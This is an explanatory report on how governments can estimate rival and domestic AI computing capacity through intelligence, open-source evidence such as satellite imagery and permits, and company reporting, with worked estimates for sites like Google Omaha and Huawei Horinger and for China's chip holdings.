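# How States Can Monitor AI Capabilities: Covert Intelligence, Open Data and Industry Reporting

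## What a state needs to know, and the three ways to find out

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities means finding out which AI systems a country can build and at what scale it can run them. Governments want to know this about rivals and about companies on their own soil. They can spy, gather evidence that anyone may lawfully obtain, or get figures from the companies that make the chips, run the data centres and train the models.

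Systematic government monitoring of AI is a fairly recent idea. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage economies and traffic data to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI beyond occasionally consulting experts. They wanted governments to build the capacity to monitor AI themselves. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect changes. One pilot project they suggested was tracking the share of AI talent, data and computing resources that each actor controls.

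They also did not want governments to have any access to company information that an ordinary customer lacks, and they expected much of the raw material to be public because AI researchers published freely. Companies now disclose very little of the technical detail they once did. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) noted in a 2026 report on automated AI research that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on how models improve with size in 2022.

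### Why governments want the figures now

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a world-class language model. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that America's 18 intelligence agencies and organisations were "caught off guard", according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. It said China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030.

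Published estimates of China's position still disagree. IFP puts the American advantage in computing capacity at about 10 to 1 and the lead in model capability at about eight months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives figures of roughly 16 to 1 and six and a half months. Neither estimate of the capability lead accounts for models China may be withholding. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that outsiders know little about unreleased Chinese models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

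These numbers matter because they can affect how far a state is willing to slow AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical, and due in large part to fear of a hidden Chinese advantage. If so, better figures will help less than one might hope.

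Diplomatic agreements are another reason for states to monitor AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, as the US Treasury secretary recounts in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. For the incident channel to work, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large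 AI companies to report serious incidents, said Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Compute, architecture and processing volume

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a company adjusts these parameters by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that needs the most calculation. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and a company can run many copies at once. Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Some models use only a small share of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token.

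Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Data centres house large numbers of these chips and provide the power, cooling and networking they need. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations done, and FLOP/s is the rate at which chips can do them. Because chips differ, this report measures them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined peak 8-bit performance (calculation with coarsely rounded numbers). One H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 such operations per second. No fleet works at its peak all the time, and utilisation is the share of the peak that does useful work.

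A government trying to size up a country's AI has three quantities to find:

- **Compute:** the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations, or the amount of calculation done. Training compute is the total FLOP that went into one model.
- **Architecture:** a model's design, meaning its type, its number of parameters, how many of them are active for each token, and the kinds of data it handles.
- **Processing volume:** how much work AI systems do in a period, usually in tokens a day.

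An example with invented figures shows why none of these can substitute for another. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 H100e, with a peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A company that trains one model there for 100 days at 30% utilisation uses about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and serves no customers. Now suppose the company uses the same chips to serve customers instead. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 10% utilisation, the data centre can process about 8.5 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 430 million people using 20,000 tokens each. With a model of 20 billion active parameters, the same chips at the same utilisation can process about 43 trillion tokens a day.

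A data centre's building, grid connection and chip count are the same whether it is training models or serving customers. Even a perfect chip count therefore gives only an upper limit on training compute and on processing volume, not the split between them. That split is not obvious. According to IFP, leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop the next models than to serve customers. A state also can't work out a model's size from its training compute, which is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens, because a model with twice the active parameters and half the data has the same total. Similarly, a huge daily volume of tokens could come from a huge fleet of chips or from a modest fleet running a small model.

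A state that looks only for big sites will also miss most of the places where a model could run. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), but the trained model can run on a cluster of just a few.

Capability depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited by Barnett imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a capability estimate based on last year's relationship between the two may be badly wrong. Governments still start from compute, mostly because it is physical. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, as Sastry and colleagues point out, but large-scale work takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The chips also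 come from very few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

### Covert collection, open data and industry reporting

In covert collection, intelligence agencies secretly gather information through people, interception, computer intrusion or classified sensors. IFP, for example, recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI direct collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads, the laboratories' computer systems, their IT suppliers and semiconductor companies.

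Open data is evidence anyone may lawfully obtain, such as permits, company filings, official statistics, published models and commercial satellite images, from which analysts can estimate the size of a site. Working with it is usually called *open-source intelligence*. Its practical appeal is that researchers need no classified information, investigatory powers or partnership with AI companies, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a proposal for detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems from public evidence. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* gives an example of its limits. The security company Recorded Future could often see in procurement records that the Chinese military was acquiring AI models and servers, but it could not always tell what for, and China had spent two years tightening control over such information.

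Industry reporting is information that companies give a government, by choice or because the law requires it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily accepted US government testing of their models. The government's testing centre, CAISI, had by then done about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased systems, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. Companies know their own figures better than any outsider can, but they may have reasons to slant them. The UN board's scientists hold that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

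Some sources are hard to assign to one of the three methods. An agency that buys a commercial dataset, such as shipping records, is using open data if any other customer could lawfully buy it. If the seller deals only with intelligence services, the purchase is closer to covert collection. The classification of leaks and whistleblower reports depends on who receives them. What an engineer tells a newspaper becomes open data once it is published. Passing the same facts secretly to a foreign intelligence service makes them covert collection. If the engineer gives them to their own government under a whistleblower law, they resemble industry reporting, except that the company never agreed to send them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead groups spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities together as human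 intelligence.

Official statistics are easy to misread because open data may be built from industry reports. For example, a ministry may publish a total for data-centre electricity use that it added up from company returns. If the companies under-reported, the total is too low as well, and an analyst who treats the total and the returns as confirming each other has counted one source twice. Checking them requires evidence with a different origin. Economists have compared China's growth figures with its energy consumption, for instance, and taken the mismatch as a sign that growth was exaggerated.

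That precedent comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, who sorted ten methods by whose cooperation each one requires:

- **National technical means** need none from the state under suspicion. The phrase is the arms-control term for a state's own methods of monitoring others, such as satellites. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
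- **Access-dependent methods** need that state's permission. These are inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- **Hardware-dependent methods** need agreed rules for advanced chips, and so the help of their manufacturers. The two examples are chips that report their location and chips that report unauthorised use.

This division is useful to diplomats, who need to know what to negotiate for. It is less useful for judging how a figure might mislead, because it counts import records, banks' reports of suspicious payments and grid data obtained by espionage all as national technical means, though each is prone to different errors.

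Which sources a state can use depends largely on law. A state can compel companies in its jurisdiction to answer questions and can punish them for lying, but it may not have chosen to. In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin noted in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The US government usually has no such power over those companies, so it may need covert collection to get information that Chinese regulators receive through industry reporting. This is presumably why IFP's list of targets starts with Chinese regulators.

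The main way around this is to question suppliers, which a state can do where a rival depends on that state's companies for chips or rented computing. IFP proposes that the US export-control bureau collect chipmakers' customer information in a registry, which would also support intelligence collection.

### How exact the answer has to be

A state can accept the most error when it is assessing a rival. The United States is well ahead whether it has 10 or 16 times China's compute, and most decisions based on the estimate would probably be the same. Missing a development altogether does more damage than an imprecise estimate. A better chip count would not have helped anyone anticipate DeepSeek's model, which stood out for how well it performed with few chips.

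To enforce domestic rules or export controls, a state needs evidence about a specific company, shipment or training run that would stand up in court. Suppose a law applies above 10^26 FLOP and an outside estimate puts a run at 1.2 × 10^26, give or take 30%. The low end of that range falls below the threshold, so the estimate justifies an inquiry but not a penalty. Within its own borders, the state can then demand the records, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, without new technology.

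Export controls are harder to monitor because the chips or their users are abroad. Wasil and colleagues offer as a model the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign buyers of American defence goods before and after shipment. Rented computing makes monitoring harder still. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Department moved to restrict such access on 16 November 2026. Officials enforcing that rule need the customer lists of foreign data centres, since a count of chips inside China is of little use for this purpose.

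Verifying an international agreement is the most demanding, because it means establishing that something is absent. Barnett says states must be able to show their rivals that no significant untracked compute lies within their borders, including at sensitive military sites. In another invented case, a country holds 2 million H100e and a rival's estimate is accurate to within 20%. That would be excellent for a threat assessment, but it leaves a treaty with 400,000 H100e in doubt, enough to fill four of the data centres in the earlier example. Wasil and colleagues add that detection has to come before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. The evidence may also have to persuade other governments, which is awkward when showing it would expose a secret source.

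The level of assurance a state needs depends on the agreement. Barnett, who is considering a ban on training above a set amount of compute, concedes that agreements based on legal liability or companies' own safety reports need far less monitoring. Equipment that could check a rival's chips without exposing the rival's secrets is still immature, and IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the monitoring until the equipment matures, as they do for nuclear material.

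## Measuring a data centre from public evidence

A count of a country's AI chips often starts with individual data centres, because outsiders can see the buildings but not the chips inside. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes a database that estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of nearly 100 AI data centres. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the share had reached 46% by 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world's total of AI chips is itself an estimate.

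The analysts find a site, confirm that it is an AI data centre and date its construction. They then estimate its power from its cooling equipment and use that estimate to infer how many chips it holds. The early steps rest on what they can see, but the later ones rely increasingly on assumptions.

### Finding and dating a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. Sometimes they have only a rough location. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

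From above, a data centre is a large flat-roofed box, much like a warehouse or a factory. Three kinds of equipment together give it away:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units extend outside the building, on the roof or along the walls. They are usually rectangular, with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These stand in rows beside the building and usually run on diesel. They look like plain containers, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
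- **A substation.** In the United States it is typically an open grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

A building similar in size to a data centre but with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

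Analysts date construction by comparing satellite images taken over time. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with pixels ten metres across, detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Judging when a building starts operating is harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) treats the first building at that Nebraska site as operational from April 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and its surroundings had looked finished for five. Other sites offer more direct evidence, such as water vapour above a cooling tower. Moving fans can also leave coloured "ghosts" in a satellite image, because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment.

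Construction permits provide some details that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites. Permits also record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

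### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the site has to get rid of that heat. The amount of heat its cooling equipment can remove is therefore a guide to its IT power, the electrical power that its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI uses this formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead**

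*Capacity per cooling unit* is the heat one unit can remove, in megawatts (MW). The analysts estimate it from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, using relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They count the *number of cooling units* in an image. *Cooling overhead* corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

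Companies and utilities often quote the power of the whole facility instead. To compare the two, the analysts multiply IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Unless they have better evidence, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

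Google's data centre in Omaha is the clearest test of the first term. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the estimate.

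The 210.5 MW figure is the heat the towers can remove, not the building's IT power, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. Putting that capacity into the formula with a cooling overhead of 1 to 1.2 would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each of Omaha's three buildings. Spare towers, or towers that run well below their rated capacity, could explain the gap.

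### From power to chips

The second formula turns IT power into a number of chips:

**Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

*Chip power* is the rated power of one AI chip, which manufacturers usually publish. *Server overhead* is the ratio of a whole AI server's power to that of its AI chips, since a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. *IT overhead* is the ratio of the site's IT power to the power of all its AI servers, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. For example, a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power and non-Nvidia servers whose chips are rated at 1,000 watts would hold 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,000 chips.

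The analysts calculate H100e by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit performance and dividing by the H100's. In its product data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations. The quoted figure is double the one that applies to most uses. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

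The chip type is the hardest factor to establish because satellites cannot see it. Owners occasionally reveal it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes one entry in which analysts combined posts by Elon Musk with images of gas turbines that appeared to be connected, and concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GPUs were running. Usually the analysts infer the type from estimates of which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip.

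The Omaha figures show how much this assumption affects the estimates. Each building has 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first, opened in April 2024, has about 40,000 H100e and the second, opened that November, has 48,000. It estimates that the third opened in June 2026 and has 111,000. The near-threefold increase comes entirely from the chips Epoch AI infers are in each building. The images would look the same if Google had put older chips in the third building.

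Chips improve quickly enough that power alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large sites, found that the leading systems' performance doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled every 13 months.

### A Chinese site: Huawei Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the building-by-building timeline. The estimate takes five steps:

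1. **Choose the buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so the analysts left that zone out. Four finished buildings with dense cooling remained.
2. **Estimate the power.** The cooling equipment on those four buildings implies 286 MW of IT power.
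3. **Allow for empty racks.** A report put rack occupancy in the surrounding development area at about 76%. Applied to all four buildings, this cuts 286 MW to about 217 MW. Only three of the four were running by August 2026, with about 170 MW between them.
4. **Infer the chips.** Huawei's estimated sales, with a lag of four months between sale and use, suggest a mix of two chips in the first building, mostly the Ascend 910C with some of the older 910B, and only the 910C in the others. That makes about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or about 1,500 watts of IT power for each chip.
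5. **Convert to H100e.** Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 H100e (its resemblance to the occupancy rate is a coincidence). The 910Cs therefore come to about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

Epoch AI also checked its cooling-based estimate of 286 MW against other equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports estimates of 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The three estimates agree fairly well on how much power the buildings can take, but they are no evidence of what is in the racks.

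The estimate depends heavily on the occupancy rate. The same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full and about 53,000 if half were. The 76% figure covers a whole development area, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese counterparts. If Huawei had managed to equip the three buildings with those chips, the total at 76% occupancy would be around 200,000 H100e, with no visible difference in the cooling towers.

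Cottier and Bye add that their figure would account for about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, which they find plausible. This is only a weak check, because they had already used the same sales estimates to infer the chips. Their 90% interval for the site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a factor of almost four. Even the top of that range is only about 13% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is good enough for the comparison they wanted to make, but its range is far too wide to show that Huawei was keeping to a limit of, say, 100,000 H100e.

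A few sites from the database show how far power and computing capacity can diverge. The figures for the second Chinese site come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and the last column is computing capacity divided by power.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
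| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but roughly a quarter less computing capacity. Ranking countries by the power of their data centres would overrate those with less efficient chips, such as China.

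### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. Where they had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

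Those results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The largest error was higher before the analysts tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. According to a further analysis, which is more useful for planning, an IT power estimate should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means roughly 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lies outside that range. This range does not include the uncertainty about chips and occupancy.

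It helps to have several sources for the same site. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI, the analysts had six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The midpoint of the range is about 12% higher, so the result depended partly on their judgement about which sources to believe.

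In the worst published mistake, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. They noticed the error because the resulting estimate, 1.5 gigawatts (GW), was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that inflated a figure by 40% would probably have gone into the database.

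Cleared land and half-built shells are better evidence that capacity is coming than of when it will arrive. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. Its later figures for IT power, with 20% to 50% added for cooling and other overhead, suggest that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have done so and that Abilene very probably has. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which the forecast marked as borderline, has 636 MW of IT power, so it is still short. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, isn't among the five largest sites in Epoch's database, the smallest of which has 473 MW.

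### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are most useful when a company has made a specific claim about construction. The Federation of American Scientists study checked one such claim at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the data centre builder Khazna was putting up a 100 MW site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the site's perimeter and disturbed earth inside it.

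In a press release on 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork appears to have been nearing completion only around August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but describes the announcement as optimistic or timed to make progress look faster than it was. Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 for the "initial project phase". The first date was doubtful from the start, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

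The second case is Colossus, xAI's older data centre in Memphis, which has 200,000 GPUs. Here the study concentrated on recognising equipment. The local utility had published an annotated image giving the capacities of two substations as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about as large as the second, so the study inferred about 150 MW for it too, which matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. This estimate was possible only because the utility had published the capacity of the similar substation. From the cooling equipment, the study estimated the site's capacity at between 200 and 500 MW. The published capacity is 300 MW, but a range that wide was likely to include it.

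The images gave clearer evidence about the site's gas turbines. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an October satellite image shows 12. Campaigners had sent up an aeroplane to take the aerial photographs, but the study argues that a satellite image could also have revealed the extra turbines. Counting large objects and comparing the total with a permit is much easier than estimating chips, and a regulator can act on the result.

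### Were the early doubts right?

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of their argument, the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all hard to determine from an image.

Later work has partly answered them on power. Epoch AI's estimates of power capacity are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, which is good enough for many purposes. But average consumption at the sites in its database is typically only 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. An analyst cannot tell from a cooling tower's size where in that range a site falls on a given day.

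Heim and Pilz are still right about chips. At both Omaha and Horinger, the chip type came from sales and ownership data, and the number of chips was derived from the type. Better records of who buys which chips have contributed as much to the progress since 2024 as the images have. If those records are wrong for a country, for example because of smuggling, every site estimate there will be wrong in the same direction.

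The Federation's study is framed as a reply to the sceptics but reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends using images to verify construction and visible equipment rather than to measure computing capacity. It also suggests photographing the foundations before the roof goes on to estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold. This would improve estimates of the space available, but not of which chips fill it.

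### What the method misses

The largest gap is in coverage of small sites. The Federation's study deals with data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with nothing distinctive outside. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity. The sites in its 46% coverage are also far from a random sample, because it mostly prioritises the largest, so analysts can't estimate the full total by doubling its figures.

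Some large sites lack the equipment the cooling model relies on. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but designs are changing in other ways too. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site under construction in Inner Mongolia where air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop, with no need for a conventional central chiller plant. Such sites must still release their heat, but a model based on familiar kinds of cooling unit may misjudge the amount.

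Even a perfect estimate of a site's chips may not show who uses them. AI companies rent much of their capacity, often under secret arrangements. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as Omaha's user but marks this as speculative, and describes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab. For a state trying to work out what one company could train, uncertainty about who uses the chips may matter more than a 40% error in the power estimate.

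Evidence is also thinner in some countries than in others. American permits vary by state and county, and 404 Media notes that not all construction information is public even there. Omaha's estimate draws on an air-quality permit, while Horinger's relies on company disclosures and a local government notice. For Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI lists only satellite images, its cooling model and its estimates of which chips were available and how efficient they are. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They sell a competing database with more than 1,000 Chinese facilities. They explain that the biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

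All of this assumes the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone. An operator could install more cooling than it needs, or put AI servers in a building that resembles Horinger's north zone and accept slower, more awkward cooling. Classified satellites and secret grid data might expose either trick, but commercial images alone probably wouldn't.

### Images, money and people

The evidence an analyst needs depends on the step. The resolutions below come from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists. A smaller number means a sharper image.

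| Purpose | Resolution | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new buildings and roofs | 10 m | Free from Sentinel-2 |
| Generators, substations and large cooling units | 50 cm or finer | Commercial, or older images free on Google Earth |
| Fans on each cooling unit | 30 cm or finer | Commercial |
| Heat from a working building | 3.5 m thermal | Commercial |

Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image of a site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The study calls this prohibitive for many researchers, but it is trivial for a government. To illustrate with invented numbers, buying four new images a year of each of 100 sites, at $2,000 an image, would cost $800,000 a year. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger alone at $6.4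 billion. Clouds can delay an image by days or weeks, so a government that needs to know about a particular date should order images well before it.

Thermal images could help show when a finished building starts operating, which is the weakest part of the dating. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that the company can detect a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. This is a vendor's claim, and thermal images would still not reveal the type of chip inside. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to take thermal images and video, which also help to identify cooling equipment, but a foreign government can't count on permission to fly a drone over a Chinese data centre.

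Skilled analysts are harder to get than images. The Federation's author is a trained imagery analyst with years of experience, and warns that newcomers may find the work difficult. A government team would also need someone who knows cooling equipment well enough to avoid the Fairwater mistake, and people who can read permits and company documents in the local language. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find and search permit databases, but its staff still do some of the searching and checking by hand.

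## Counting the chips a country holds

A government can estimate a country's compute without finding every building. Chips leave traces when someone makes, sells, ships or rents them, and an analyst can add up those traces instead:

**National total = lawful imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad − retired chips**

The most detailed public count for China is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026. It estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is roughly a seventh of the world total, which Epoch AI put at about 20 million. A companion ChinaTalk estimate based on demand also came to 2.8 million.

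| Component | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the total but contribute about three-quarters of the uncertainty. The overall interval is wider than it needs to be. Its low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would be nearer 2.2 to 4.1 million. They aren't fully independent, since a server that disappears from a Malaysian data centre could be counted in both the smuggling and the rental estimates.

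### Lawful imports

Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, so analysts can start from reliable financial reports. ChinaTalk takes most of its import figures from Epoch AI, which estimates how many of each chip model were sold by dividing its revenue by its average price. China bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI's count of about 1.5 million H20s therefore implies a price of around $12,000 each. If the true average price were 10% lower, the count would be about 11% higher.

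The method works best for chips made only for China, though it is imperfect even for these because Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere. Nvidia published no separate revenue for two earlier Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers those sales from Nvidia's total Chinese business. China's share of A100s is harder still to estimate because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide until the export controls of October 2022. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of them. The high estimate is twice the low one, but the difference matters little here because all of China's A100s come to only about 62,000 H100e.

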